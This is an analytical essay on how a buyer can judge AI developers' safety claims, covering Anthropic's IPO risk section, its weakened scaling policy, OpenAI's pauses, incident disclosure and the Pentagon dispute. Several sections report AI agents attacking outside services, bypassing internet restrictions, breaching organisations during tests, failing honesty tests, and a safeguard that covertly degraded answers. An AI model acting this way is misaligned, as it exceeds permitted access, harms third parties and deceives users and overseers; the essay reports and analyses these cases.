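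The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, or about 28%, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But length is a poor measure of how candidly a company discusses extinction. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff and being unable to pay for computing power.

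The subject matter is more unusual than the length. Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an IPO filing, which would mean that SpaceX did not. SpaceX did warn investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual imagery, and could attract regulators' attention. These are risks to SpaceX from how people use its product now. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gave similar warnings in their annual reports for 2024, covering inaccurate or harmful output, bias, privacy and copyright.

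### Safety as part of the sales pitch

In its IPO filing, Anthropic also presented safety to investors as a reason to buy its shares. It described a "different approach from that of a typical company" and suggested that it was best placed to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The founders' opening letter sorts these dangers into misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", the filing's term for developing AI for humanity's benefit.

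Anthropic's seven founders have a financial interest in how the company presents existential risk. Each planned to sell about $260 million of shares and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

Anthropic admitted that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is a serious problem for a company that earned more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. If customers mostly pay for the newest and most capable model, every month of extra testing costs money. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

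Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risk warnings in its prospectus. After Anthropic added results through the end of October in a later version of the filing, the prospectus took effect on November 18 and the company priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The sale closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

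Investors may still have believed the warning. Suppose the probability that AI kills everyone is *p*. If humanity survives, an Anthropic share is worth *A* and another company's share is worth *B*. If it doesn't, both are worth nothing. Their expected values are therefore (1 − *p*) × *A* and (1 − *p*) × *B*. If *A* is larger than *B*, the Anthropic share has the higher expected value for any *p* below 1, so even an investor who expects a 25% chance of extinction has no financial reason to prefer the other company's share.

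A smaller disaster can change which share the investor should buy. Let *A* be $100 and *B* be $95, and suppose there is a 10% chance of an incident that cuts Anthropic's value by 60% and doesn't affect the other company. The Anthropic share is then worth $94 on average, so the investor should buy the other one. The warning about a safety incident and a public backlash matters more to a share price than the warning about extinction. The bank is in much the same position, since extinction would harm it equally whichever developer it had signed with.

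### Candour, legal cover, marketing or understatement

The simplest reading of the warning is that Anthropic believes it. Staff were saying similar things long before there were shares to sell. Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who visited the company in 2023, found dread to be a dominant theme of his conversations there, in a passage Willison quoted. Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning". Hubinger's statement also supports this reading, because a company trying only to look responsible would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for superintelligence.

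Lawyers would have wanted some version of the warning anyway, because a shareholder who loses money can sue over a risk that the company left out. Companies therefore list nearly everything, and Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic had another reason for caution because its leaders had warned of extinction for years. If the filing had omitted that risk, a shareholder could have accused the company of hiding what its own chief executive believed. DMNews argued that the warning is there because the law protects people who buy the shares, and that nobody consulted the rest of the public. Chakravorti (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and called for a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

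Legal requirements do not fully explain the wording, since other companies under the same rules have written about AI in much narrower terms. David Hsu of the Wharton School described the risk to CBS News as "not an ordinary technology risk".

Critics have long suspected that developers' warnings of existential risk are marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic made both claims to investors. It described AI as offering "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss for five years and had helped set its products apart, until securities law attached liability to the subject. Critics such as Mensch also allege self-interest. Big Technology's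 *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported in 2025 that some in the industry see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to control AI's progress and shut out competitors.

The charge that Anthropic's warnings about extinction are marketing is fairly weak when applied to its business sales, because its sales material largely leaves extinction out. The charge is more plausible for other audiences. Samin says that Anthropic's public statements attract idealistic recruits, as OpenAI's nonprofit structure once did. Those recruits could be worth more than an advertising campaign in a field where a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads. Proof that the warnings attract staff or investors would not show that Anthropic made them up, because a warning can be both sincere and useful to the company.

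Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Thezvi, thinks Anthropic's filing is too mild. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it plays down both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. He also thinks the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Pachocki singled out the race towards this kind of development as risky.

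His complaint about grammar is partly justified. A warning about what could happen if AI "is misused" leaves out who would misuse it and who would have built it, so a reader could assume that the danger comes from less responsible people. But Anthropic named its own models when it wrote about hidden objectives and failing oversight. Hubinger's estimate is still much blunter than the filing's "could pose", and an investor who read both would probably find the estimate more alarming, although both came from the same company in the same autumn.

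### Evidence that would separate the readings

A buyer cannot tell from the warning alone whether Anthropic is sincere or only protecting itself. Suppose the buyer starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If a sincere company would include such a warning 95% of the time and a self-protecting one 80% of the time, reading it should raise the buyer's belief in sincerity from 50% to just 54%. If a self-protecting company would include it only 20% of the time, that belief should rise to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show that how much the warning should change the buyer's mind depends on how often a company would write it without believing it.

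OpenAI's prospectus will be the best evidence of how much lawyers shaped Anthropic's warning of extinction. It will come under the same law and cover similar technology, but from a company with a different narrative. If OpenAI also warns of extinction, lawyers were probably responsible for much of Anthropic's wording. SpaceX is a less useful comparison because its investors were also buying rockets and satellites, although Musk has warned about AI for years and his lawyers also had to keep the filing consistent with his public statements. OpenAI's filing may take a while. According to Business Today, Altman said the company had delayed its listing to address safety concerns, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both explanations could be true.

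The US securities regulator's correspondence with Anthropic could help establish sooner whether the warnings about loss of control reflect legal caution or candour. The regulator normally publishes its comments on a filing, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after the prospectus takes effect. If its staff had to ask for the warnings, legal caution becomes more likely. If Anthropic included them from its first draft, candour becomes somewhat more likely, though good lawyers might have anticipated the request.

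Private statements would test both the marketing and the understatement readings. If staff treat extinction as a slogan in internal messages, that would be strong evidence for the marketing reading, while messages much gloomier than the filing would support thezvi's view. Outsiders rarely see such messages, but lawsuits can force companies to hand them over, and California's suit might force OpenAI to do so. Records of what lobbyists tell officials would also test Samin's claim.

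The bank can run its own small test by asking sales teams about their leaders' warnings. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline, so the bank can ask Anthropic's sales team what that means for the assistant it is about to buy. It can raise Pachocki's worries about self-improving AI with OpenAI. If a sales team can explain the warnings and say what the company has changed because of them, the bank has some reason to think the warnings affect the company's work.

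## When a safety commitment is credible

A sales team can explain its leaders' warnings well and still work for a careless developer. The bank can't watch a model in training, and most of what it hears comes from people trying to sell to it. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970, when George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars.

### Lemons and signals

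The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but a buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car for sale gets worse and offers fall further.

Suppose a careful developer's service is worth $100 to the bank and costs $90 to provide, while a careless developer's is worth $60 and costs $50. If the bank can't tell which kind it is dealing with and thinks the two are equally likely, it will pay at most $80. The careful developer would lose $10 at that price, so it leaves the market or, more plausibly in AI, stops spending on care. The bank ends up with a service worth $60, although it and the careful developer would both have gained from a deal at $95. Akerlof's argument applies less well to product safety than to frontier safety, because the bank can learn a fair amount about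 a product's reliability from its own trial.

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) describes one way employers can distinguish between applicants whose productivity they can't observe. If less productive people find education harder, a degree can tell the two groups apart even if the course taught nothing useful. The equivalent for an AI developer is a costly signal, an act that costs a careful developer less than the benefit of being believed but costs a careless developer more than that benefit.

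| Act | Benefit of being believed | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | 100 | 60 | 140 | Careful gains 40; careless would lose 40 |
| Published policy | 100 | 5 | 5 | Both gain 95 |

Only the careful developer sends the costly signal, so the bank can believe it. Both developers publish a policy, so the bank learns almost nothing from seeing one, though it might learn something if a developer won't spend even the 5 it costs to publish. The result depends on how much buyers reward safety. If the benefit fell below 60, neither developer would send the costly signal, and if it rose above 140, both would.

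To be credible, a safety commitment must be harder for a careless developer to make than for a careful one. Expense alone is not enough, because a $10 million donation to safety research costs every developer the same amount. Letting outside evaluators look wherever they like takes some staff time for any developer, but a careless one also faces the consequences of whatever the evaluators find.

Promises are harder to judge because most of the cost comes later. Suppose a pledge to pause costs 5 to publish, and keeping it would cost a careful developer another 55 and a careless one another 135, giving the totals of 60 and 140 in the table. If breaking the pledge costs only 10 in bad press, the careless developer can make and break it for a total of 15 and gain a benefit of 100. Even the careful developer would save money by breaking it. The penalty would have to exceed 95 to deter a careless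 developer from making the pledge.

The bank should therefore ask what a commitment cost the developer, who could verify it, and whether the developer could reverse it.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the industry's best-known promise to pause training. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could still halt the company's development, the original 2023 text "implicitly" required a pause if safeguards fell behind. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens.

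The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Use interim measures of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to stop; Anthropic explains the risk and its decision in a risk report |
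| A more capable model is in training | Pause until the required security is in place | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it doesn't yet match |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | The most demanding safeguards are recommendations to the industry |
| Plans for later safeguards | Higher levels, largely undefined | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

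A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some later safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

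The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, thought this incentive and the problem of acting alone were real. They pointed out that the old policy had an escape clause, at first only for an "extreme emergency". From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

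Critics replied that such a closely watched promise should have been harder to drop. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been "a credible signal" of danger and might have pushed others to act, while a risk report that admits to high risk and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. They still favoured the new policy on balance, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

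The pledge had probably become a weak signal well before Anthropic dropped it. A pause costs more as a company grows, and according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion when it published the first policy to $380 billion in the month it removed the pledge. The penalty for breaking the pledge was mostly embarrassment, which is unlikely to have grown as much. On a prediction market, the probability that the policy would ever lead to a pause fell from roughly a third to about 2%, dropping at each revision. A bank that took "binding" literally had more to lose from the change than people who followed the policy closely and had already discounted the promise.

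Anthropic's existing safeguards are better evidence, because it has already spent money and staff time on them. It introduced its third level of protection in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.0 of its policy keeps them. In the earlier policy, Anthropic estimated that the security measures at this level would need 5 to 10% of employees. A developer that didn't care about theft of its models would have little reason to employ so many people to prevent it. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which outsiders could check much more easily than a promise to be ambitious.

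The new conditional promises are more believable than the old pledge in the cases they cover. If Anthropic has a clear lead, a delay doesn't immediately put a rival ahead, so Anthropic gives up less by keeping the promise. But Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken that promise, because considering a pause requires almost nothing of the company.

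The bank wouldn't get a firmer pledge from either of the other two candidates. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

### Pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI

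According to OpenAI, after its models attacked Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, it halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). In its account of the road to Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI said it restarted its large frontier run on August 28 under new security requirements.

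OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026).

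OpenAI said its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the original Astra came out some weeks late as a result. If a new flagship earned an extra $200 million a week, a number invented for this example, a three-week delay would cost $600 million.

A pause after a public disaster is weaker evidence of care than the same pause before one, because after a disaster a careless developer might pause too. Suppose that continuing would have carried a 30% chance of a second attack costing $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Pausing would then save $600 million on average, which cancels the cost of the delay and makes the pause a less expensive signal than it looks.

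The cancelled release is more persuasive because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. But customers don't want a dishonest model, so a developer that cared only about sales might also have cancelled the release. OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue from the improved version.

| Act | Cost to the developer | Who could verify it | Could the developer reverse it? |
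|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Little until a pause came due | Anyone could read it, but Anthropic judged when it applied | Yes; Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's current safeguards | Staff and engineering, already paid for | Outside testers, in part | Yes, though it has promised to keep them |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | "Great cost", with no figure | Mainly OpenAI's own staff | Yes; OpenAI decided when to restart |
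| The delay to Astra | Some weeks of sales | Customers could see when it arrived, but not the original plan | No; the weeks are gone |
| The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Extra sales from the improved model | Customers can see that it isn't on sale, but not the full test results | Yes; OpenAI could release it later |

The bank can verify a missing product much more easily than a missing training run. It could ask OpenAI whether any of the developer's new outside assessors has seen records of the pause, since METR's assignment covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

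An act can also be public and irreversible without showing that a developer is careful. Mistral releases its models' weights, so anyone can examine them, and it can't take them back. It told Axios that business customers can build in the controls they need and that open, independently examined models are a check on a few powerful companies. Both arguments are reasonable for a bank with a strong technical team. But publishing weights is no harder for a careless developer than for a careful one. It may be easier, because users can remove safeguards that a careful developer would want to keep. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that models with public weights might be unable to pass its tests against misuse.

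### Disclosed incidents as evidence

Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, reported escaped models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer would need to know how many tests each model took, and under what conditions, before concluding that Mythos was more dangerous.

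Developers' own reports are even harder to compare. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year. One monitors its agents closely, notices eight and reports them all. The other barely monitors its agents, notices two and reports one. If the bank deducts a point for every reported incident, the first developer loses eight points and the second loses one. The first could improve its score by hiding incidents or by monitoring less, which would also save money.

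A developer that cares only about its sales will disclose an incident if

*D* < *q* × *H*,

where *D* is what disclosure costs it, *q* is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and *H* is the cost if that happens. If disclosure costs 10 and the chance of discovery is 20%, *H* has to be above 50. A bank can encourage disclosure by making *D* smaller and *H* larger. It could, for instance, respond to a reported incident with questions and to a concealed one by removing the developer from its approved list.

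System cards create the same problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its 319-page card described a safeguard that would quietly worsen the model's answers when someone appeared to be using it to build a rival frontier model. Researchers found the passage within hours, and one called it "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users and apologised, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The criticism was fair, since customers need to know when a product has been deliberately made to perform worse. But Anthropic would have avoided that criticism, at least for a while, by leaving the passage out of the card.

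Ignoring incidents would also be a mistake, because an escape is evidence of weak containment. The bank could record each incident's severity and separately score the developer's response. The scale below is a suggestion, and its time limits are only examples.

| | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer noticed while it was happening | The developer noticed later, but before anyone else | The victim or another outsider noticed first |
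| Reporting delay | It told those affected within 3 days of noticing | It told them within 30 days | It took longer, or waited for a leak |
| Repair | An outsider confirmed the fix | The developer says it fixed the cause | No fix, or a similar failure followed |

OpenAI would score badly on this scale for the Hugging Face attack. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. That earns OpenAI a zero for detection. It responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring, but the agent that bypassed its internet restrictions in September probably reduces OpenAI's repair score to zero too.

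Anthropic is harder to score without knowing when it first noticed its three breaches, so the bank should ask. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, and the tests involved went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If it found the breaches in late July, it reported them quickly but had missed them for up to three months. If it found them in April, its monitoring worked but its reporting was slow.

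A developer with no reported incidents should get no score on this scale, rather than full marks. The bank can ask it how it monitors its agents, how many hours of testing it has reviewed and whether an outsider has tried to get past the monitoring. A developer could try to look diligent by reporting dozens of trivial events, which is another reason to record seriousness separately.

### Company structure as a commitment

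Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum told TechTarget that CIOs want vendors with "durable governance principles, even under political pressure", because choosing an AI supplier is a decade-long decision. A developer can try to make its principles last by giving someone else the power to enforce them. This commitment device works only if the people who would want to abandon the principles can't remove the enforcer.

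Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This protects directors who choose caution, since they can justify it by the company's purpose. But the directors decide how much profit to give up, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they balance the two, so the bank can't enforce the company's purpose as a customer.

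Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their special class of shares lets them elect a growing part of the board. In April 2026, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority for the first time, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic also let the Trust demand an outside review of any risk report and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. These powers help buyers because they make it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer.

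The Trust's control over the company's direction is weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust have to approve the report. Under version 3.0, the board only had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

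In June, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* presented the Trust as the last possible brake on Anthropic and predicted that the prospectus would show how strong the Trust was. Thezvi read the prospectus in October and concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special share of their own, and that they and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take over once enough founders had left, but he thought it looked like a body for good governance in general, not one focused on AI safety. If he is right, the Trust can protect Anthropic's mission from outside shareholders much better than from its founders.

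OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business under a reorganisation completed in October 2025. The business is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general approved the plan on terms that let a safety committee at the foundation halt the release of a model, even one that passed the company's own risk thresholds. State officials have authority to supervise charities, so someone outside OpenAI has a legal reason to pay attention.

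But formal power may be hard to use. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and a staff revolt brought him back. A foundation that stopped a profitable release could face a similar revolt, with far more money at stake.

| Structure | Power on paper | Who could get around it | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors may put the public purpose ahead of profit | The directors, by weighing the purpose lightly | Nothing directly |
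| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors, orders outside reviews | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Read any published review |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints directors; its committee can halt a release | Staff and investors, through pressure | Complain to state officials |

These structures would be more convincing if they had visibly stopped something. The bank could ask OpenAI whether the foundation's committee had any part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The answer would be good evidence that the structure works if the committee had overruled executives, but not if it learned of the decision afterwards.

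### Promises that a customer could enforce

A contract can give a vendor more to lose by breaking a promise, even if no trustee or state official acts. Kate O'Neill, founder of the consultancy KO Insights, told TechTarget that a vendor's values "will get stress-tested by power, procurement leverage, regulatory swings and geopolitics", and advised CIOs to build their own controls instead of relying on published commitments. The bank can write commitments into its contract and also build its own controls.

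Enforceable terms on product safety already exist. For example, a customer with a zero-retention contract can sue if the developer keeps its data. Terms on frontier safety are much rarer, and the best-known ones bind the customer, such as the limits that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon. No public contract appears to give an ordinary business customer a remedy if a developer weakens its safety framework, though some large customers may have negotiated one in private.

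Such a clause would need its own remedy. Courts usually compensate a customer for its losses, and the bank loses nothing measurable on the day a developer deletes a pause pledge. A right to leave would be more useful than a right to sue. The bank's lawyers could ask for:

- a copy of the safety framework attached to the contract, with 60 days' notice before the developer weakens it;
- a right to cancel without a fee, and to recover any prepaid money, if the developer does weaken it;
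- notice within a few days if any of the developer's models enters an outside system without permission, including during tests;
- confirmation from a named executive, once a year, that the developer has followed the framework.

One bank's clause would hardly affect a developer's decision about a frontier model. If a pause would cost the developer $600 million and the bank pays it $5 million a year, the developer would rather lose the bank. If 1,000 customers of that size had the same right to cancel, $5 billion a year would be at risk, and losing just over 12% of them for a year would cost the developer more than the pause. But changing models often takes weeks of engineering, so most customers would probably stay. The clause would be more likely to influence the developer if industry bodies such as FS-ISAC put it in their standard forms, because a developer can refuse one bank more easily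 than a whole sector.

Developers could also protect themselves by promising less. If any weakening of a safety framework lets customers leave, a developer's lawyers will want one so vague that nobody can prove it has become weaker. Anthropic had a similar problem when its own thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. The bank could therefore start with the duty to report incidents, which a developer with good monitoring can easily meet. A developer that would prefer not to look for incidents is more likely to refuse, so the bank would learn something from a refusal before it signed.

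## Governments as customers and as judges of vendors

A developer's restrictions on how customers may use its models can attract some buyers and drive away others. In February 2026 the US government broke with Anthropic over two such restrictions, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was legal. Governments also test models, ban some and investigate their developers, so their opinions can affect private buyers that have no government contracts.

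### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits because it could neither see what the military asked its special version of Claude to do nor block a forbidden use.

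In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon AI contract, which made accepting it a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address.

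Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

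More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

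### What each side argued

The Pentagon's main argument was that a military has to know its tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a March memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to object to that, as would a bank that had to phone a supplier for permission while trying to stop a fraud.

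In November 2026, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield-management software, in remarks that Freedom Bunker quoted. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits over which the negotiations broke down, as the California court described them.

The Pentagon also called the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If they did, accepting the limits would have changed little about what the military could do. The limits matter most for uses that are legal but that Anthropic considers unsafe or wrong, and the two sides disagree about who should decide those cases. An elected government has a strong claim to make military decisions, and a company has a strong claim to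 refuse work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve employees with security clearance. After criticism, it added wording against deliberately using the system to spy on Americans. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

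If OpenAI described the deal accurately, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. Anthropic delivered a fixed copy of Claude that it could not alter or shut down, whereas OpenAI would operate filters on a live system. Fear of supplier interference therefore doesn't explain very well why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently. OpenAI's acceptance of the "lawful purposes" wording and its less hostile relations with the administration probably explain more.

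### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | Illegal (August 27, 2026) | Legal, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |
| Does a supplier need hostile intent? | Yes; the law is about sabotage by an adversary | No; what the supplier does is enough |
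| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company. Lin doubted that officials believed this. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties on a critic, or do so without first giving Anthropic a hearing.

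The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

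By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's copy of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had resolved them. Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

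Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what the product will do, Anthropic had written its limits into a contract and argued about them for months.

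The majority's reasoning could apply to nearly any frontier developer, since all of them train their models and build in refusals. Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If Anthropic is right, a developer's safeguards make it eligible for the label, and an official decides whether to apply it. A buyer therefore can't infer from the label that Claude is less safe or reliable than its competitors.

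On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, and used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models as an argument for excluding the company.

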